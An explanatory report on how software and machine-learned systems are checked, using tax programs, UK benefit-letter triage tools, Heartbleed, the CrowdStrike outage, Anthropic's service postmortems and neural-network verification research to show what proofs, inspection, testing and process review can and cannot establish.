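# Checking software infrastructure and machine-learned systems by their outputs, and the limits of doing so

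## Programs, learned models and the ways of checking them

Software assurance means gathering evidence that a computer system does what people need it to do. Tax offices, hospitals, banks and telephone networks all run on software, and *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) argues that knowing why software works matters as much as knowing why bridges and aqueducts do. For most of computing's history, this evidence was about code that programmers wrote line by line. Many systems now also contain machine-learned parts, whose behaviour comes from examples, and some older ways of checking do not work on them.

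For example, a government might run one system that computes income tax and another that sorts citizens' letters by urgency, so that staff open a letter about an eviction tomorrow before one about a new address. The rule for computing the tax is written in the tax code, but nobody has written down the rule for urgency, and probably nobody could.

### Programs and specifications

A program consists of written instructions that a computer carries out. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a paper written for lawyers, describes a program as taking a set of inputs and producing a set of outputs. Suppose the law charges no tax on the first 10,000 of income and 20 percent on the rest. A program that calculates this tax subtracts 10,000 from the income, returns zero if the result is negative, and otherwise multiplies the result by 0.2. For an income of 30,000, it returns a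 tax of 4,000.

Even a short program can behave in ways that are not obvious from its text. Bernardi and colleagues write the factorial function (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) in OCaml and Haskell, in almost identical words. For n = 30, the Haskell program returns the correct answer, 265252859812191058636308480000000, but the OCaml program returns 458793068007522304. Ordinary integers in OCaml have a fixed size that is too small for the correct answer, so the result wraps around to a smaller number without warning.

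The Haskell answer is right only because it matches the definition of the factorial. That definition is the specification, a statement of what a system must do that is precise enough to decide whether a given behaviour conforms. Kroll and colleagues describe a specification as a set of invariants, which are facts about a program's behaviour that stay true whatever the input. "The tax is never negative" and "a higher income never leads to a lower tax" are both invariants of the tax program, but the full rule is needed to determine the amount of tax.

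Specifications range from formal ones that a machine can process to ideas that exist only in an engineer's head. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, gives an example from the middle of this range, a function that computes tax deductions and is described by reference to the relevant part of the US tax code. One developer can write the function from that description, and another can rely on it without reading the source code. Kästner also concedes that complete, formal specifications are rare in ordinary software. Teams routinely rely on vague ones, along with a lot of conversation and testing. The tax function is therefore a favourable case, chosen because its rule is unusually explicit, although even tax law needs interpreting.

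### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, while validation means showing that both the system and the specification serve people's actual purpose. Kästner illustrates the difference with a function that returns the next day's date. The specification asks for the Gregorian calendar, and the function is correct and passes every test against it, but the customer has no use for it because they wanted the Hebrew calendar.

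In 2018 officials estimated that between 135 and 270 women in the UK may have had their lives shortened because they had not received an invitation to a final breast screening. The final report, which Bernardi and colleagues cite, traced the failure to a mismatch between how the national service specifications expressed age and how the IT system defined it. An upper age limit of 70 can end on the seventieth birthday or on the day before the seventy-first, and a program can match one reading while the health service needs the other. *Executable Specifications as First-Class Independent Verification and Validation Artifacts* (2026) points out that a machine-checkable condition can still encode the wrong behaviour, so a specification needs a credible source of its own, such as a documented requirement or a mathematical constraint.

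People use "verification" and "validation" differently. Bernardi and colleagues treat formal verification as one kind of validation, while Kästner sets the two side by side. NIST, the US standards institute, has asked for public comment on how people define testing, evaluation, validation and verification for AI. The distinction matters more than the labels. Most verification, whatever the technique, begins with a specification that reflects the requirements, as *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) observes, because verification needs something to check the system against.

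### Training a model

The letter sorter lacks that. A programmer could start a list of alarming words, but "I am at the end of my rope with your forms" is a complaint, and a polite note that mentions in passing that the heating has been off since Tuesday may be an emergency. People therefore turn to machine learning. Giray (2020), in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems*, describes this as a change in who produces the program. Instead of a programmer writing it, an algorithm searches a large space of candidate programs for one that scores well on a chosen measure. The result is a learned model, a function whose numerical parameters, called weights, are set by training on data rather than by a programmer.

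*Urgent Journal Messages*, a public record from the UK Department for Work and Pensions dated October 2025, describes a fairly simple tool that flags online messages from benefit claimants who may be at risk of harm. The tool processes around 2 million messages a month. It searches each message for certain words and phrases, each of which has a weight. The weights of those present determine a probability that the message is urgent, and the tool flags the message if this probability passes a threshold.

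Training such a model requires data, a loss and many small adjustments. The data are examples labelled with the desired answer. The department used 53,635 messages that specialist staff had marked as urgent and a random sample of 5,354,268 others, about a hundred times as many, and held back a fifth of the total for testing. The loss measures how far the model's answer is from the desired one. For a model of this type (a logistic regression), the probability of urgency is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is a baseline weight plus the weights of the phrases found. The usual loss is −ln p if the message was urgent and −ln(1 − p) if it was not, so the loss is large when the model is confident and wrong.

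An invented message contains "evicted" and "tonight" and is labelled "urgent". All weights start at zero, so s = 0, p = 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. To lower the loss, the training algorithm takes the difference between the label (1 for urgent, 0 for not urgent) and p, multiplies it by a step size, and adds the result to each weight involved. With a step size of 1, the baseline and the two phrase weights all rise to 0.5. For this message, s is then 1.5, p is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. Training on a message labelled "not urgent" lowers the weights of its phrases. After many rounds over the whole collection, the weights settle near values that make the average loss as low as the algorithm can get it.

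Nobody decided how much "evicted" should count. Kroll and colleagues conclude that someone who reads the source code will therefore find the method of learning but not the rule learned from the data, which is in the weights.

Training data partly take the place of a specification, and the model learns their faults too. The department reports that its staff had flagged only messages with particular key words. Some urgent messages without those words therefore entered the training set as examples of non-urgent messages. A model can have a low loss on such data because it reproduces the mistake.

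The department's figures for 2024 show that about 15 of every 100 messages the tool flagged counted as urgent (a precision of 15.3 percent), and that it flagged about 80 of every 100 urgent messages (a recall of 79.7 percent). These figures would be unacceptable for a tax program, but they may be quite acceptable for a tool that only changes the order in which staff read their messages. The department expects low precision for so rare an outcome, and staff still read the messages without a flag. Kästner concludes that judging a learned model is a matter of validation, which means asking whether it is good enough for a particular job, because no specification exists that would make it correct or incorrect. A model can therefore make a wrong prediction and still be worth using, whereas one wrong amount in the tax program is a bug. Kästner adds that this difference is not due to randomness,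 because most trained models give the same answer every time they receive the same input.

The Department for Work and Pensions also has a system for paper letters, described in its November 2025 record, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. The system covers about 25,000 scanned documents a day, for which the department has "no automatic handling rules". It looks for signs of vulnerability, such as financial hardship or a risk of suicide. It does not rank letters by urgency, but it is close to the imagined letter sorter. The department considered rule-based text matching and chose BART, a neural network in which layers of simple calculations feed into one another, with about 406 million weights. A patient reader could go through the message tool's weights phrase by phrase, but a single weight in BART has no such plain meaning because its effect depends on millions of others.

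### Language models and agents

Both of those tools return labels, whereas a language model returns text. A department could use a language model to sort letters by asking it how urgent each letter is and why.

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Training follows the procedure above, with stretches of existing text as the examples. The desired answer at each position is the token that followed in the text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Developers usually then train the model further on examples or ratings of good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing it.

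To produce an answer, software converts the user's text (the prompt) into tokens. The model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, either the most probable or by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the end of the sequence. The model then runs again on the longer sequence, and this repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end. Suppose the prompt contains a letter and the question "Is this urgent, and why?", and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.2. If the software picks "Yes", every later token, including those in the explanation, depends on a sequence that contains "Yes". The explanation is produced by the same procedure as the answer, and it may or may not describe what made "Yes" probable.

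Giray repeats the textbook definition of an agent as something that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to pursue goals. Today's AI agents are mostly language models in a loop. The model produces text that names an action, such as a database search or an email, and ordinary software carries it out. The result goes back into the token sequence, and the loop repeats until the task is over. A letter sorter of this kind might look up the sender's file, book a telephone call and forward the letter to a local office before reporting "urgent". Its final answer could still be right even if it had forwarded someone's medical history to the wrong office. An agent's outputs therefore include every action it takes, and a test that checks only final answers leaves out much of what can go wrong.

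### Four ways of checking

*Quality Assurance Basics*, a chapter of Kästner's textbook, sorts the methods of software engineering by whether they run the software, study it without running it, or look at the process behind it. Mathematical proof falls into the middle group, next to code review, but it gives a much stronger kind of assurance and deserves a place of its own. That makes four ways of checking a system:

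- Prove: a proof looks at a mathematical description of the system and shows that a stated property holds for every input its assumptions cover.
- Inspect: a reviewer, or an analysis tool, looks at the code, the design or the weights without running anything.
- Test outputs: a tester runs the system on particular inputs and looks at how its answers and actions compare with the desired ones.
- Examine how it was made: an assessor looks at the process, including the requirements, the choice of training data, the reviews and the handling of known defects.

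All four methods work for the tax program. A mathematician can prove that it returns the lawful amount for every income, a colleague can read its few lines, a tester can enter 30,000 and check that the result is 4,000, and an assessor can find out who approved the rule and when.

There is less documented evidence for the letter scanner. Before deployment, the Department for Work and Pensions tested it on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters. Once it was running in a controlled live setting, staff reviewed its results by hand every day. These are all tests of outputs. The department also lists a data protection assessment, an equality analysis, a review by the government's internal auditors and an external assessment, which mainly examine how the system was made and managed. It reports no proof, and a proof that the scanner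 finds the right people would need an exact statement of who those people are. Anyone with access can inspect the weights, but there are 406 million of them. Assessing any system of this kind means working out which of the four ways of checking remain available and how much each can establish without the others.

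## What dependence on shared software does to verification

Even a tax program of a few lines needs an operating system, a database of people's incomes, an encryption library to protect data in transit, and often a cloud company's computers. The other software, data and services that a system needs are called its dependencies. A proof that the few lines are correct does not rule out a wrong tax bill, because other people wrote most of the software that produces the bill.

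### When software is infrastructure

Some dependencies are infrastructure. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) study a shared computer system for biologists. They argue that infrastructure is a relation between a thing and the people who use it. The water supply is infrastructure to a cook, who relies on it without thinking about it, but not to a plumber, whose job is to work on the pipes. Star and Ruhleder list several properties of infrastructure, including reach beyond a single site, an existing base that constrains what people build next, and invisibility until something breaks.

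This report treats software as infrastructure when many systems share it, people rely on it by default, it is hard to replace because so much else depends on it, and most users notice it only when it fails. Software can be important without meeting this definition. A mistake in the tax program costs people money, but the tax office knows that it has the program and who maintains it, and can test it against the law. By contrast, thousands of other organisations use the encryption library in the office's web server, and quite possibly nobody at the tax office chose it.

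Language models can depend on shared infrastructure and also be infrastructure that others depend on. *Accountable Software Systems*, by Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues, records a 2023 seminar talk in which Corinne Cath argued that generative AI products depend on a small set of cloud companies for computing power. A business that builds on such a product depends on both the model and the cloud it runs on.

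### Guarantees with conditions attached

Dependencies have their own dependencies. The encryption library needs a compiler to turn its source code into machine instructions, the compiler needs an operating system, and the operating system needs hardware that carries out instructions as its manual describes. Star and Ruhleder conclude that infrastructure has no absolute boundary that anyone could define in advance. Whoever verifies a system therefore has to stop somewhere and assume everything beyond that point works.

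*Igloo* (2020), a method for proving properties of programs that run on several computers and exchange messages, states such assumptions explicitly. Its guarantees hold only if the mathematical model of the environment includes everything the real operating system, hardware, network and attackers can do. Someone must also have started the programs with the right settings, and the proof tools must be sound. Researchers can prove some of these assumptions, for example by verifying the operating system too, but no proof can remove the assumption about what attackers can do.

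A component's guarantee has the form "if the environment satisfies A, the component does G". Connecting two components is safe when what one guarantees covers what the other assumes. Suppose a date service returns 4 March as 04/03 and a tax program expects the month first. Each component meets its own specification and passes its own tests, but together they give the taxpayer a deadline of 3 April. This system lacks what the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016) calls compositionality, meaning that the desired properties of the whole follow from the verified properties of the parts. The report also notes a practical obstacle: the parts of a distributed system often belong to different organisations, and some may not be available for study.

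Experience with CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, suggests that these conditions deserve as much attention as the proof. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that users have found far fewer bugs in it than in ordinary compilers, and that those bugs were in the specification and in the parts that the proof assumes are correct.

The problem gets worse over time, because evidence about a component applies to the version that someone examined. If a fault appears on one day in a thousand and the developers release a new version every two weeks, the chance of seeing the fault during the life of any one version is about 1.4 percent. Years of operation without a visible fault are then mostly evidence about versions that nobody runs any more, and each new version might have introduced another fault.

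### Fifty components at 99.9 percent

Suppose a service needs 50 components, and each works 99.9 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all 50 work at once about 95.1 percent of the time (0.999^50). The service is therefore down for nearly 18 days a year, compared with about nine hours for a single component.

Real failures are rarely independent, because some of the 50 components will run in the same data centre or contain the same library. For this one service, the overlap helps. The service works 95.0 percent of the time if no two components ever fail at the same moment, and 99.9 percent if all 50 always fail together. Assuming independence gives about 95.1 percent, which is close to the worst case.

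Shared failures make backups less effective and can disrupt many organisations at once. Two interchangeable servers that are each down 0.1 percent of the time are both down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year if their failures are independent. If half of each server's downtime comes from a cloud region they share, that rises to more than four hours a year. Similarly, if a thousand hospitals each lose their records system on one day in a thousand, and those days are unrelated, about one hospital is affected on a typical day and its neighbours can take its patients. If all the hospitals depend on one faulty component, they lose their records systems on the same day, even though each hospital's availability figure is unchanged.

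One failure can also cause the next. Dubey's *Seer fixes Seer* describes an outage in February 2026 at Sentry, which sells error-monitoring software. Sentry's product sent requests to a Google language model in several European regions and had reserved capacity in one of them. When the model became intermittently unavailable, most requests to the reserved region still succeeded. But Sentry's software blocked any region after six failures in a short period, so it blocked the reserved region too. The traffic moved to regions without room for it, which began refusing requests, and within minutes the software had blocked every region in Europe. Between 80 and 90 percent of requests for issue summaries failed. Sentry's engineers had a rule against blocking reserved capacity, but they had implemented it only in the United States.

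The frequency of such failures is hard to measure. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis by the measurement company Ookla, which counted the days on which US users' problem reports about a service exceeded ten times that service's median. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had a combined six such days from January to March 2025 and 51 in the same months of 2026. Claude accounts for 39 of the 51. It drew almost no reports in early 2025, so part of the rise probably reflects a growing number of users compared with a low median. The same analysis gives more direct evidence of shared failure. Faults at Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in October 2025 quickly became visible to people using AI products.

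### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free, open-source library that encrypts connections for websites, mail servers and much else. Heartbleed, a fault discovered in OpenSSL in 2014, had been in its released versions for two years.

The fault was in a minor feature called the heartbeat, which one computer uses to check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short piece of data and its stated length, and the second sends the data back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send five bytes, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive the five bytes followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or private encryption keys. The fix discards any request whose stated length is too large.

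*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that between 24 and 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first, including at least 44 of the top 100. It also identifies more than 70 models of vulnerable devices and software packages. Owners of those devices had to find out that OpenSSL was inside them before they could do anything about the vulnerability.

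Anyone could have read the faulty code. A core OpenSSL developer reviewed it before adding it to the library, and people routinely ran automated checking tools on OpenSSL. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) explains why these checks missed such a simple fault. Developers mostly write tests for correct input, and the heartbeat worked perfectly with correct input. Testing OpenSSL against other implementations would not have helped, because those were also trying to follow the standard. Some teams measure how much of their code the tests execute, but this cannot reveal a missing line. Most commercial code scanners, which look for errors without running a program, could not handle the complexity of OpenSSL's code. Only one person was working on the library full time.

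An engineer at Google eventually found the fault by reviewing the source code. A Finnish company, Codenomicon, found it independently within two weeks, using a tool that sends malformed input. The code's openness made both the discovery and a quick repair possible. But widely used software is not necessarily checked by many people, and its wide use may even encourage each user to assume that somebody else has checked it.

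Durumeric and colleagues scanned for servers that were still vulnerable, but found that their scanner recorded a server as safe whenever the test timed out, because "not vulnerable" was the default value. They estimate that this mislabelled between 6.5 and 10.5 percent of hosts.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a small update that put more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update was a file of patterns for recognising attacks and contained no program code. The installed software, called the sensor, reads the file and compares the patterns with activity on the machine.

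CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of pattern that was defined with 21 fields to compare, although the sensor supplied only 20 values. The company released the sensor with this pattern type in February 2024. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. One of the patterns sent out on 19 July had a real criterion in that field, and the sensor read past the end of its list of values when it tried to check it. This part of the sensor runs inside the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole machine.

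CrowdStrike had run 12 automated tests of the new pattern type, chosen to represent how customers would use it. All 12 had a wildcard in the 21st field, so they tested only the other 20. The new type also passed a stress test that used a pattern designed to match any possible value. Several successful releases to customers followed, again with wildcards. Each success looked like further evidence that the new type worked, but none tested the condition that mattered, a 21st field without a wildcard.

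A separate program, the validator, checked every file before release, including the one with the fatal pattern, which it approved. The validator compared the file with the written definition, which specified 21 values, and had no information about what the sensor actually supplied. Its guarantee held only if the sensor matched that definition, and the sensor did not. More checks based on the same definition would have added almost no protection.

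The speed of change mattered too. CrowdStrike puts each new Windows sensor through Microsoft's certification programme, with extensive tests using the latest pattern files at the time. But CrowdStrike uses these files to respond to new attacks without waiting for a new sensor, so customers soon run a certified sensor with files that did not exist when it was certified.

CrowdStrike now checks that the two numbers agree, stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and runs tests with a real criterion in every field. It also releases pattern files in stages, starting with a small group of machines.

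### Learned components

In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described a similar problem in machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Technical debt is programmers' term for shortcuts that save work now but create more later. They argued that machine learning adds new forms of it because a model's behaviour depends on data as well as code. They summed up one form as "changing anything changes everything". Training sets all of a model's weights together, so a change in one input can alter how much every other input counts. They also warned about undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's output without its developers knowing. If a call centre planned its staffing around a letter sorter's urgency scores without telling the sorter's developers, retraining the sorter could leave the centre short of staff even if the new scores were better.

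Recent faults at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, show the same difficulty in newer systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that runs the models. These faults made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

- From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8 percent of requests at first. A routine change to how the company distributes traffic, on 29 August, raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour.
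- On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers began to give high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An English question might get an answer with Thai characters in the middle.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing the next token exposed an older fault. A fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this by accident, and Anthropic's engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the problem it was there for.

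Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. Users still noticed the decline before the company identified it. Anthropic admits that "we relied too heavily on noisy evaluations" and adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer can still pass the evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where things went wrong.

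A benchmark might reveal little about misrouted requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly on the right servers and 60 percent on the wrong ones. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 points, while on a test of 1,000 questions chance alone moves the score by a point or more. If 16 percent are misrouted, the score falls by 3.2 points. A careful tester might notice that, but only if the test ran at that hour and used the same servers as customers' requests.

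Some users were affected far more than the average, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, later requests in the same conversation tended to go there too. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. A person whose requests went to a faulty server all afternoon had good reason to complain, even while the average looked normal.

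Anthropic had another such episode in 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which it published that April, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the product around the model. One was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later step, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole product, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed the fault in most sessions, made it hard to reproduce inside the company, so the staff were in effect testing a slightly different system from the one customers had.

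Anthropic released another of the changes, an instruction to keep answers short, after weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in quality. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3 percent drop. For the remaining change, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, knowing that quality would fall slightly, and reversed this when users said they preferred the better answers. The software worked as intended, so this was a failure of validation that only users could have revealed.

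Both accounts come from the company itself, and outsiders cannot check most of the details. But the company is unusually frank about failed checks, which it has little reason to invent.

### How far modular design and staged release help

Engineers have good answers to many of these problems. A list of famous failures makes those answers look weaker than they are, because most changes to shared software cause no trouble and nobody writes post-mortems about them.

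Modular design divides a system into parts with defined inputs and outputs, so that a fault in one part need not spread. Anthropic's figures from 2025 show how well this can work. Of the three faults, only misrouting affected customers who reached the same models through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. It peaked at 0.18 percent of requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, a commentary on these incidents, recommends arranging access to the same model through a second host in a different region as a fairly cheap protection. This would not help if the model itself were withdrawn. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all users after a US government directive, and they disappeared from Amazon's platform as well. Customers then needed a different model that they had already tested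 for the job.

Lawrence points out in *Auto AI and Machine Learning Systems Design* that modularity has a drawback, because when each team looks after one component, no team is concerned with the operation of the whole. He thinks statisticians have good tools for testing a single model, and that the lasting difficulty is how components interact after people have put them to new uses and forgotten their original purpose. The mismatch at CrowdStrike was between parts made by the same company, and a customer who combines products from ten companies is less likely to find such a mismatch.

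Staged release means sending a change to a small share of users first and watching for problems. Had CrowdStrike sent its file to 1 percent of the affected machines, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million, and the company would have known within minutes. Staged release would have worked there because crashes are quick and obvious. Anthropic released changes to small groups first in 2025, but the faults still got through because slightly worse answers are hard to tell from ordinary variation. Staged release would not have caught Heartbleed either, because it produced no symptoms in two years of ordinary use.

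Rollback, or returning to the previous version, also depends on someone noticing the fault. Anthropic took eight days to reverse the setting that produced stray characters. Even a quick rollback cannot undo damage already done. A machine that keeps crashing may be unable to download a corrected file, and CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) records that it took until 24 July for more than 97 percent of sensors to be back online. After Heartbleed, updating OpenSSL fixed the vulnerability, but attackers might already have copied a site's private key. Durumeric and colleagues found that of the sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, only 10 percent replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14 percent of those that did reused the old key, which made the replacement useless.

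In both Heartbleed and the CrowdStrike crash, a program read past the end of its data. A proof that the program never does this would have prevented both failures, and such a proof does not require writing down everything the program is supposed to do. Nobody knows of a comparably simple property whose proof would have kept Claude's answers from getting worse.

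## Specification and proof, and where they stop

A proof that OpenSSL's heartbeat feature never reads past the end of its data covers every message anyone could send, while a test of the feature covers one message. A proof can do this because one short argument can apply to infinitely many inputs.

### How a proof covers every input

Many of these arguments depend on an invariant. In a program that repeats a step, this is a fact that is true before the first repetition and that each repetition preserves. Suppose a program works out how many full monthly instalments fit into a tax bill. The bill B is a whole number of at least 0, and the instalment d is a whole number of at least 1. The program starts with a count q of 0 and a remainder r equal to B. As long as r is at least d, it subtracts d from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is that B = d × q + r and r is never negative.

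- At the start, q is 0 and r is B, so the equation holds.
- Each repetition lowers r by d and raises q by 1, which leaves d × q + r unchanged. The program subtracts only when r is at least d, so r cannot fall below zero.
- The program must stop, because r gets smaller every time. When it stops, r is less than d, so exactly q full instalments fit.

For a bill of 4,000 and instalments of 300, the program returns 13 with 100 left over. The argument shows that the program is also right for every other bill, as long as the instalment d is at least 1. If a clerk enters an instalment of zero, the program never stops, so some other part of the system has to reject that entry.

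In model checking, a software tool instead takes a finite model of a system and visits every state the system can reach, looking for one that breaks the property. Suppose two programs each need exclusive use of a taxpayer's file and payment record, and one takes the file first while the other takes the record first. Each program can hold nothing, its first item or both, which makes nine combinations. Six can occur, and in one of them each program holds one item and waits forever for the other. Testers might run the programs for months without hitting that state, but a model checker finds it immediately. The drawback is that the number of states grows very quickly with the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations.

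For larger programs, people write proofs in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core that controls access to memory and hardware). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code worked correctly.

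### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. People sometimes suggest that this makes this kind of work hopeless.

No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever returns a negative number. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, ignores the result and then returns −1. The new program returns a negative number if P finishes, and returns nothing if P runs forever. A procedure that could decide whether programs return negative numbers could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

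The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs, such as seL4 or the instalment calculator. A verification tool can still be useful even if it sometimes returns "unknown" or accepts only programs written in a restricted style.

A similar confusion arose over a paper in which Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can guarantee mathematically that a sufficiently complex AI will never perform an unsafe action. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objects to popular summaries that took the paper to mean nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. Engineers can choose to build a system that they know how to prove something about, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary one.

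### Errors in proofs, and proofs about the wrong thing

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a proof may contain an error, whether a person or a program produced it. Someone who finds the error learns almost nothing about how often the product fails, which could be constantly or hardly ever. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce the problem of errors in proofs, and proof checkers have done so.

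They considered the other problem more fundamental. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may differ from the real ones. For example, a mathematician could use an invariant to prove that the OCaml factorial program multiplies the numbers from 1 to n, but the proof would be about whole numbers of any size, and OCaml's integers have a fixed size. Bridge builders cover such mismatches with a safety margin, such as a beam stronger than their calculations require. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no clear equivalent, because nobody knows what it would mean to make a program 50 percent stronger.

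"Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (1993) said that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. The seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler suggest that some now exist, although the bugs that users found in CompCert were mismatches between its formal specification and what that specification was meant to describe.

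### Local robustness

The practical obstacles to checking a neural network that labels images or letters are the amount of computation required and the lack of a specification. Rice's theorem is not the main obstacle, because the network performs a limited number of calculations and stops. A computer can also represent only finitely many inputs of a given size, so in principle someone could check them all.

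Researchers have mostly dealt with the missing specification by choosing a property that they can write down. The most common one is local robustness:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is a particular input, such as a photograph stored as a list of numbers, f(x) is the label the model gives it, and ε is the largest change allowed. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single colour value. The property is that no change within this limit alters the label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a more general form, in which no input in a chosen set may produce an output in an "unsafe" set.

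Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a tiny network might take one input x between −1 and 1 and output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with any output above 1.5 considered unsafe. A quick method calculates limits for each unit separately. Each unit returns a value between 0 and 1, so the method shows only that the output is between 0 and 2, which doesn't rule out an unsafe output. It ignores that the two units can never both be positive. Splitting the problem into two cases accounts for this. The output is x if x is at least zero, and −x if x is negative. Neither can exceed 1, so the network is safe.

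Each additional ReLU in a network can double the number of cases to check. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that a network with n ReLUs can require checking 2^n cases, which is more than 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. They also prove that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every network would also give a fast way to solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found one.

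The worst case need not be typical. Katz and colleagues built a tool that splits cases only when necessary, and applied it to 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is sufficiently close and on a collision course. This is a stronger kind of result than local robustness because the property specifies which answer would be wrong. The proof was possible because the inputs are physical quantities such as speed and direction, which an engineer can use to define dangerous situations.

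### What verifiers can handle now

An annual competition tracks progress in neural network verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on 13 tools and a main track of 24 sets of problems. The previous year's event had eight teams and 16 sets in its main track, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

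The best tool in 2026 settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 percent, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. People propose these problems with existing tools and short time limits in mind, and a deliberately simple tool that Ladner and colleagues included as a baseline settled 46 percent. The result therefore does not show that verifiers can handle 94 percent of the networks people use.

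The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, about a third as many as the letter scanner at the Department for Work and Pensions. Some of the 18 problems set for it allowed changes to only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The image transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Their problems allowed each colour value to change by at most one step in 255.

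Training a network to be robust can also make it less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5 percent of test images correctly. When each colour value could change by up to two steps, the best tool could prove that the answer stayed correct for 66.0 percent of the images. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of eight steps, classified 57.2 percent of images correctly and was provably robust on 35.5 percent.

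Work on language models is at an earlier stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits on attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier token counts, in the first two layers of GPT-2. That model dates from 2019 and has 124 million weights. The main experiments used five text samples. The results apply to steps inside the model, not to the text it produces.

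Both of Littlewood and Strigini's problems reappear here. The tool that came fourth gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one newcomer gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The competition now includes problems with known answers, and others with deliberately hidden counterexamples, to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. The mismatch between description and product comes from rounding. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so an input very close to the boundary between two labels can get one label in the proof and the other on the machine.

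### The letter sorter has no such property

People want the letter sorter to satisfy "for every letter x that is urgent, f(x) = urgent". A verifier cannot check this property, although it looks like the ones above, because nobody has an exact description of the set of urgent letters. A program that could recognise exactly those letters would already be the perfect letter sorter, so faster verifiers would not solve the problem.

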